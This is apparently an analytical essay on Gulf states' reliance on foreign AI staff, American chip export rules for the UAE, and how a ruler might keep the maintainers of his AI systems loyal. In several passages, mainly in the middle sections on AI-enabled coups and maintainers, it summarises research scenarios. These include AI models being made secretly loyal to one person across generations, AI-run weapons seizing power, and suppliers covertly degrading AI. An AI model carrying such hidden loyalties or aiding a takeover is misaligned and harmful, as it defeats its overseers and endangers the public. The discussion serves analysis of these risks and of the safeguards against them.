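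Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, is the region's largest AI project. The Emirati company G42 builds it through its subsidiary Khazna (G42, 2025), and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Nvidia supplies the chips, and the UAE owns the land and supplies the electricity. Because American companies run the machines, the president can't simply order a foreign employee to keep them on if OpenAI's managers in California have told the employee to turn them off. He could threaten to deport the employee or send soldiers into the building, but the soldiers couldn't run the systems.

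### How the chip rules changed

Nvidia designs most of the chips that Gulf data centres use to train and run advanced AI. US export law covers these chips even after they leave America, which gives the US government a say over who buys and runs them and what they are used for.

G42 first made itself acceptable to American officials by removing equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed a binding agreement to meet US standards on security, export controls and checks on customers. The agreement also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

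Even this wasn't enough at first. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the Trump administration approved large chip exports to the UAE in October 2025, but only for American companies. The commerce secretary said that only data centres managed by approved American operators could run the chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that G42 was to get 20 percent of the UAE's future supply. The wider deal allowed up to 500,000 chips a year, so about 100,000 would have gone to G42 and the rest to data centres under American management.

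In November 2025 the US government approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain (US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*), enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two months later the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still urging officials to publish them.

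G42 says it keeps regulated American chips in a separate computing environment that it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It says it screens staff, restricts who can enter or log in, and records what they do. In February 2026 it also promised a system that would continuously show where the chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system would let American policymakers check for breaches of US export rules.

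The screening limits a ruler's choice of staff. Gulf governments have usually been free to replace one nationality with another, as Kuwait did when it replaced Palestinian teachers with Egyptians. But a company that wants American chips has to consider whether Washington will accept its engineers, and a Chinese specialist would presumably have a harder time getting approval than an Indian or a Briton.

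### Who can get the chips now

The current rule dates from July 2026, after the UAE had supported the United States in the war on Iran. It moves the UAE into a favoured group that includes many American allies. But the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires a licence for advanced AI chips, and exempts only the government and companies on an approved list. Everyone who receives or uses the chips must be on that list.

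| Who wants the chips | Position since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, but this doesn't cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
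| Other companies in the UAE | Must apply for a licence or a place on the list |
| Saudi companies, including Humain | Not covered by the new rule |

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), also describes chip access as limited to approved entities. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy chips almost freely, without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. It warns that Chinese companies could find it easier to use American chips remotely through data centres in the UAE.

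Washington gave up a lot of oversight, as Just Security says, but G42's exemption ends in April unless the company becomes American or wins a new approval. In September Bloomberg reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision. TNW, which relayed the report, sees American ownership as the only arrangement that wouldn't need renewing.

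The UAE has built a national AI company and may have to sell most of it to Americans to keep it supplied. That would reverse what happened with oil in Saudi Arabia, which bought Aramco from its American owners in stages and trained Saudis to run it. Sheikh Tahnoon could perhaps remain chairman, but he couldn't deport the new owners, who would answer to American law.

G42's current position is a little like that of the foreigners it employs, because its permission has an end date and officials of another state decide whether to renew it. Those officials can also change the terms quickly. The July rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register, without public consultation, because American law exempts export-control rules from the usual procedure. A later administration could tighten the rules just as fast.

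### What Washington could cut off

If the United States stopped exports, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. The UAE would lose access to replacements, newer models and probably much of the technical support, so the damage would build up over months or years. A ministry with its own chips could also run openly published AI models without needing permission from a model company.

American companies could cut off services on their own computers much faster. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a newspaper investigation into mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft acted without an order from Washington, and Israel is one of America's closest allies. A Gulf ruler who uses an American cloud for policing has to worry about objections from the company's staff and damage to its reputation, as well as about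 the US president.

Washington has reasons not to use this power casually. American companies have invested billions of dollars in the Gulf, and Microsoft alone expects its spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 to total $15.2 billion. Cutting off one customer would also encourage others to look for suppliers outside the United States. In a serious dispute, though, a ruler would have to rely on American companies to lobby for him.

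### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres are also vulnerable to attack, as Iran showed early in the war. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a third strike had damaged one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

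Cloud companies normally keep several data centres in each region so that others can take over when one fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the attacks damaged several sites at once and the usual backup arrangements failed. Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere, ideally in Europe. A government that keeps its data at home to protect it from foreign control would have to put copies in another country before a war, or risk losing the service when it needed it most.

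Repairs took far longer than Amazon first expected. At the start of March the company said one group of data centres would need at least a day. It had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems, work with local authorities and keep its operators safe, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. On 30 April Amazon said that its UAE and Bahrain regions still couldn't support customers' applications, and full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In July Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again, and Just Security reported that its servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

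Amazon hasn't published how many people it needed for the repairs or where they came from. Its list suggests that builders, electricians and cooling engineers were as necessary as computer specialists, and in the Gulf most of them are foreigners. The war also disrupted ports and delayed shipments of parts to the industry. Even if a government trained its own electricians, it would still need to import transformers, cooling equipment and servers.

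Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, though satellite images suggested in July that construction was continuing. Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and modest war insurance would make such a project less profitable than one in America. If American companies agree with that estimate, the UAE may have to pay more to attract the same operators.

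### Fewer people, harder to replace

AI has so far made the Gulf states depend on foreign specialists without measurably reducing their existing dependence on foreign workers. Builders and cleaners, including those who work on the data centres, still come from South Asia, while the specialists needed for the computer systems are recruited worldwide. There are few of these specialists, and a rich government can afford to pay them very well. Presight has around 700 foreign employees, while Kuwait's oil contractors have roughly 21,000.

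But AI specialists can leave more easily. In the earlier example, a foreigner who earned 100 and could earn 30 at home left only when avoiding the danger was worth more than 70 to him. An AI engineer on the same pay who could earn 90 in London would leave once it was worth more than 10. Just Security cites an estimate that only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. This suggests that many of the UAE's AI workers have studied or lived in other countries where they could find jobs, though it doesn't show how many are foreigners, because an Emirati with an American degree counts as educated abroad.

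The number of specialists could stop growing. Presight expects to hire more slowly as it reuses the same software in more countries, according to EnterpriseAM. This would help a government's budget more than its security if only the remaining engineers understood the system.

The American government is harder to replace than any of these employees. When Pakistan refused to fight in Yemen, Saudi Arabia found soldiers in Sudan, but a Gulf state has no second supplier of chips it can turn to so easily. Gulf investors have put money into French technology, including a data centre project anchored by the AI company Mistral, but that project also relies on Nvidia. The main alternative is China. G42 removed Huawei's equipment to get American chips, and it would probably lose access to them if it went back to Huawei.

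## Would the model work for rulers who depend on AI?

Gulf rulers currently import specialists to run AI systems, but people still do most of the country's work. Several writers expect more capable AI to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so a ruler would no longer need to keep those people on his side. He would then depend most on his maintainers, meaning the engineers, operators and security staff who keep his AI systems running and can alter or stop them. He might try to hire them the way Gulf monarchies hire foreign personnel.

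### Could AI free a ruler from needing people?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument that the model could work for rulers who depend on AI. (Tom Davidson is not the Davidson who wrote about Gulf expatriates.) Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that did all of this work might obey one person without question. The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers.

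They also describe how AI could be secretly loyal to one person. In their scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next. Eventually an army tests weapons that run on the company's AI, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. He can then order the weapons to seize power.

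A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that 10 percent of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Coups by human soldiers can work in a similar way. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small force that captures the radio station may convince the others that it has already won.

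*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup. It argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, run the administration and fight, and it uses rentier states as its example of what happens when that need is weaker. But even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and AI might remove the last check, which is that those people could refuse orders.

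Drago and Laine develop the comparison with oil in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect something similar from AI, because governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have little reason to invest in people. They think the effect will be stronger than with oil, which eventually runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

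Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Oil supplies about 75 percent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 percent in Norway. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If taxes on AI companies and their customers pushed the corporate share towards the Saudi level, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

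*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a worst case without claiming it is likely. A feudal lord needed a steward to manage his estate, a marshal to keep discipline and peasants to grow his food. The owners of very capable AI and robots might need none of these people, so they would have no reason to pay for a universal basic income. They would also have less to fear from unrest. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which responded to protests by buying facial recognition systems and then had fewer protests.

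*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI systems may escape their rulers' control at the same time as automation leaves many citizens unemployed and angry. The paper adds that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in any human sense, because a machine has no emotions and doesn't suffer the consequences of what it does. A ruler may not care if the machine reliably does what he wants. But he can't easily check whether it does, so he has to trust whoever builds and maintains it.

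### Why do Gulf rulers pay their citizens?

The Gulf monarchies don't fit well with the idea that rulers neglect people whose work they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is plainly wrong to claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments live on oil. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but its infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

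Oman is typical of its region. Eibl writes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that all the Gulf regimes with plentiful resources and few workers have built generous welfare systems.

Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught in Kuwait for five years, sees the country as a small trial of a society in which machines do all the work. In *Kuwait*, an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs, he calls migrants "the human equivalent of robots", while citizens live on state subsidies and guaranteed government jobs. He focuses mainly on how this affects the citizens. Some of his students couldn't tie their own shoes because maids had always done it, but he also describes Kuwaitis who used their subsidies to become successful artists. His impressions come largely from one international school, and they leave out the Kuwaitis who make up about nine-tenths of the staff at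 the state oil companies.

Barnard's comparison also raises a problem for the theory that being needed for work protects people. Kuwait needs its foreigners' work far more than most of its citizens' work, yet it can deport the foreigners and pays the citizens generously. Drago and Laine's account allows for this, since they say that powerful people care about others either because those people are profitable or because they can affect who holds power. Gulf citizens matter to their rulers mostly for the second reason.

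Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Oman's Sultan Said spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". By 1970, Marxist rebels in Dhofar were gaining ground and a second movement was organising in the rest of the country. Said's son Qaboos overthrew him that July, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 within three years. Military spending also kept growing, because oil income was rising fast enough to pay for both.

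They then tested the argument on countries around the world. In oil-rich countries that faced this kind of threat, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than it would otherwise have been, though that estimate is based on only nine countries. The overall effect on welfare was clear for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for religious or fascist ones. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, presumably because new hospitals don't satisfy people who want their own state.

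Gulf rulers have other reasons to pay. They have few citizens, so generosity costs less than it would in a country like Egypt. They can also pass some of the cost on to foreigners. Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for expatriates but not for citizens. Taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. Rulers who decide to share also have reason to be generous, since Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it.

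Drago and Laine doubt that Eibl and Hertog's finding would hold under AI. They argue that rulers would still prefer not to pay and could go back to repression once a threat had passed. AI surveillance would let rulers spot nearly every plot, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

Oman's history is some evidence against a quick reversal. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the state went on providing generous services. Rulers rarely cut welfare programmes, and one reason Eibl and Hertog give is that a cut gives opponents something to rally around. If AI could stop opponents from organising at all, though, a ruler could make the cut with much less risk. A government also doesn't have to cut benefits for everyone at once. Kuwait has taken them from tens of thousands of people by withdrawing their citizenship.

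Gulf rulers don't automatically neglect citizens whose work they can do without, so the claim about abject poverty fails. But these rulers have always had some reason to fear their citizens, and they have needed citizens to command their armies. Their generosity is therefore weak evidence of how rulers would treat citizens they neither feared nor needed.

### Who looks after the machines?

Most of these writers say little about maintainers. Forethought says the most, and considers insiders the biggest threat to an AI company's security, especially senior executives, who could demand access to models without the usual safeguards. It also sees technical staff as a risk, because they often retrain models during research and could change how a model behaves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse warn more generally that whoever controls superintelligent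 AI could use it to take over.

The others address the subject indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems don't form independent power bases "if successfully controlled", but they don't examine the staff who would control them for an autocrat. The Intelligence Curse allows that people may keep some physical jobs until robots improve. Carvalho is more concerned with foreign AI suppliers than with individual employees. Barnard's nearest example of a maintainer is the "killswitch engineer" in a joke job advert, who would throw a bucket of water over the servers.

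None of these works compares maintainers with the Gulf's foreign personnel, so using the Gulf record to predict how maintainers would behave is an inference. Forethought also wants to protect a country from a leader who misuses AI, whereas a ruler wants to protect himself from his staff, though the same access is dangerous in both cases.

Automating the maintainers' work as well could leave a ruler with far fewer maintainers and make each of them more powerful. Forethought expects AI to take over much of AI development, which could leave only a few people in charge of it. A ruler who can't inspect the system himself would still need someone to tell him whether it was loyal. If he asked another AI system from the same developer, both might have the same hidden loyalty.

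### How maintainers differ from Gulf soldiers

How well the Gulf model would work for a ruler who relies on AI depends partly on whether the ruler could hire and dismiss the AI's maintainers as easily as Gulf states hire and dismiss contract soldiers.

| | Contract soldier in the Gulf | Maintainer of a ruler's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | Thousands | Perhaps hundreds, and fewer as AI does more of the work |
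| Ease of replacement | Easy, because many men want the job | Hard if few people understand the system |
| Access | One weapon and one post | Sometimes every copy of the system and all its data |
| Profit from betrayal | Small, unless a rival for the throne pays him | Whatever a buyer will pay for access |
| Another government's hold | Usually limited | Often strong, through its courts, export laws and chip supplies |

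Having few maintainers helps the ruler. The UAE's 940 Western military personnel cost it about $282 million in 2024, and for the same money a ruler could spend $1 million a year on each of 282 maintainers. He could also vet and watch a few hundred people more closely than he could an army.

How easily a ruler could replace the people who maintain his AI systems depends on how unusual those systems are. A ministry that uses common commercial software can recruit from a large pool of engineers. A secret police force with its own surveillance system may depend on the few people who built the system, much as the Barakah nuclear plant depends on operators certified to run its reactors. The order of events also matters, because a maintainer who learns that he is about to lose his job while his passwords still work has time to do a lot of damage.

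The biggest difference from foreign soldiers is that someone with access to an AI model can make a change that reaches every copy of it, whereas a soldier who changes sides takes only his own rifle. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. In April 2025 it judged that it would still be very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system undetected, but it expected more advanced AI to make this easier.

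Only the people who train an AI model or control its updates can change how it behaves everywhere. Other maintainers have different powers. An electrician can cut the electricity to a data centre, an operator can switch off a service, and an analyst may be able to read the records of everyone in a city. The Gulf model should work fairly well for the electrician, since someone else can turn the electricity back on after the government deports him. It works much less well for the engineer who controls the updates, even though both might have the same kind of residence permit.

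Gulf rulers could trust foreign soldiers partly because a foreigner who seized power couldn't use it. A foreign engineer can't become king either, but he can sell his access to someone who could, such as an ambitious prince, or to a foreign intelligence service that only wants to read the ruler's messages. A buyer doesn't need the engineer to have a tribe or popular support.

Other governments may also have more influence over maintainers than over most contract soldiers. American courts still had jurisdiction over the managers of Project Raven after they had worked for years in Abu Dhabi, and Washington controls the supply of the most advanced chips. One foreign government could therefore have power over both a ruler's engineers and their equipment. This can occasionally help a ruler who is friendly with that government, because an engineer may be less willing to sell the ruler's secrets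 if his own government would prosecute him for it.

### What would keep a maintainer loyal?

The condition for betrayal from the example of the Gulf officers also applies here. A maintainer betrays the ruler if

p × B − (1 − p) × L > w

where, as before, p is his chance of success, B his gain, L his loss if he fails and w his wage. For the foreign officer, betrayal was worth −100.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a maintainer has a 50 percent chance of success and a buyer will pay 400 for his access. If he fails, he loses only 50, because he can do much of the work from abroad and find another job there. Betrayal is then worth 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 50 = 175, which is more than his wage of 100. He would betray the ruler for any offer above 250, whereas the foreign officer needed more than 550.

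Making maintainers easy to remove can make this worse. The calculation assumes that loyalty earns a maintainer one more year's wage. If he were sure of keeping his job for two years, loyalty would be worth 200, and he would turn down the 400. A ruler who keeps maintainers on short permits so that he can remove them also gives them less to lose by being disloyal.

The ruler can change each term in the condition.

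| Safeguard | What changes | Value of betrayal | Value of loyalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 175 | 100 | Betrays |
| Divided access | p falls to 0.3 | 85 | 100 | Stays loyal |
| Several suppliers | B falls to 200 | 75 | 100 | Stays loyal |
| Audits | p falls to 0.4 and L rises to 150 | 70 | 100 | Stays loyal |
| Higher pay | w rises to 180 | 175 | 180 | Stays loyal |
| Citizenship | L rises to 250 | 75 | 100 | Stays loyal |

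Dividing access means no one can make an important change alone. Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of development and that several people review all the code. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone can check later whether it has been altered. Forethought warns that many such measures could make staff less productive. They could also be dangerous in an emergency, if an air defence system needed an urgent repair and the second person required to approve it was asleep. And they can fail if the two people are friends, or if one buyer bribes both.

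Using several suppliers makes access to any one system less valuable. It also duplicates work, the systems may not fit together, and more outsiders know something about the ruler's government. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on AI from the same developer, since that developer could then compromise every system at once. Even separate suppliers may not prevent a coup. If Tom Davidson is right that 10 percent of the forces can win while the others do nothing, access to a tenth of the systems could still be very valuable.

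Audits help most when they can identify the person responsible. In the example, an audit that only cut the chance of success to 40 percent would leave betrayal worth 130, still more than the wage. The audit deters betrayal because the maintainer also expects a heavier punishment. But to look for hidden loyalties properly, auditors need access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably its training code. The ruler then has to trust the auditors, who could sell what they have learned.

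Higher pay is the simplest safeguard, and Gulf rulers are used to it. But the ruler has to raise everyone's pay to deter a buyer who has to bribe only one person. With 100 maintainers, raising each wage from 100 to 180 costs an extra 8,000 a year, twenty times the buyer's offer of 400. If the buyer raised his offer to 1,000, each wage would have to exceed 475.

Citizenship gives a maintainer a home and a future for his family, which he would lose if he were caught. G42's chief executive has already become an Emirati citizen. But a citizen can gain more from a change of ruler than a foreigner can, perhaps even a post in the next government. If that raised B to 550, betrayal would be worth 150 and the maintainer would betray the ruler after all. Citizenship is also worth less in a country like Kuwait, where the government has been revoking it.

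### Does a visa keep AI staff quiet?

Foreign engineers at American AI companies are in a milder version of the Gulf engineer's position. Many work on H-1B visas, which an employer sponsors. Under US rules dating from 2017, someone who loses such a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. That is longer than the 30 days in Bahrain's 2009 rules, but short for someone with a mortgage and children at school, who therefore has an obvious reason not to accuse an employer of wrongdoing.

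This fear is hard to separate from other pressures on AI staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories blamed staff silence on confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation, not visas. Until that spring, people leaving OpenAI, citizens and foreigners alike, had also risked losing their shares in the company if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

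A good test would compare how often visa holders and citizens in similar jobs report problems, whether internally or publicly. Public statements alone could be misleading, because the foreigners who speak out may be the ones with permanent residence or enough money to stop working.

Legal protection may also help visa holders less than other employees. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and back pay. But a case can easily last longer than 60 days, and by then a foreign employee may have had to leave the country.

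In the Gulf cases, workers' dependence on their employer delayed disclosure more than it prevented it. Lori Stroud, for example, spoke to reporters about Project Raven only after leaving Abu Dhabi. A ruler who relies on visas to keep AI maintainers quiet still risks disclosure by those who leave.

An autocrat should also worry that maintainers who notice a colleague has tampered with a system may say nothing if they could lose their own jobs and residence for reporting it. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a final safeguard. He could offer his own staff the same, but foreigners would have little reason to believe him while his officials could cancel any permit without going to court.

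### Foreigners, citizens or a foreign company?

The main advantage of hiring foreigners a ruler can remove is choice. He can hire the best people in the world without waiting for his schools to produce them, and none of them belongs to a local faction. He can dismiss a bad engineer without offending a tribe. This matters a lot when the technology is changing quickly and last year's skills may be out of date. But these people can also leave for good jobs elsewhere, and removing someone does the least good in the most sensitive posts.

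A privileged corps of citizens would have homes, relatives and reputations in the country, and no foreign government could call them back. Even the UAE has enough people for this. Presight employs a little over 800 people, equal to fewer than one in 1,000 of the country's 1.2 million citizens. Too few citizens have the skills, but Aramco's history suggests that training can fix this, though it may take decades. Suppliers are already helping. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares national AI projects with earlier struggles over who owned the oil, cites Nvidia's programme to train Saudi government and university engineers to develop and deploy AI models, though those engineers will presumably know Nvidia's products best.

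Hiring citizens brings back the danger that led rulers to hire foreigners. Citizens can side with a prince in the hope of becoming ministers under him. They can also strike, as Kuwait's oil workers did in 2016, and a ruler can't deport them afterwards. He could hire only relatives and members of loyal tribes, as Gulf rulers do for military commands, but he would have far fewer candidates and might get worse engineers.

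The ruler could instead hire a foreign company and leave the staffing to it. The company can replace an engineer who quits, and it has a reputation and future contracts to protect, so it has more reason than any one employee to keep a customer's secrets. This may well be the best choice for an ordinary government service, but it's riskier for anything the ruler's survival depends on.

Carvalho describes two ways a supplier could use its position. Once a customer has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, the supplier can raise its prices, because going back would be expensive. A supplier could also refuse service to a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a labour strike. The supplier might not have to refuse openly, since a customer could find it hard to prove that someone had deliberately made the AI worse.

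He also considers a future in which powerful AI is cheap enough to run anywhere. Suppliers would then have much less power over their customers, and every country could have its own system. But a ruler who stopped depending on a foreign company would need his own staff to run that system, so he would again have to choose between citizens and foreigners.

A foreign company may also refuse to build what a ruler wants. Forethought urges developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to write such limits into their contracts with governments. It points out that a government can't change those terms on its own. Forethought recommends these limits because they would protect the public, but an autocrat who wanted unconditional obedience would look for another supplier or build his own system.

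A ruler would probably combine all three, as the Gulf states do now. He could buy equipment and models from foreign companies, hire foreigners to adapt them and give trusted citizens the final say over every important change. Project Raven divided the work between Americans and Emiratis in a similar way. The arrangement protects the ruler only if the citizens understand what they are approving. Otherwise, they have to rely on the foreigners' explanations.
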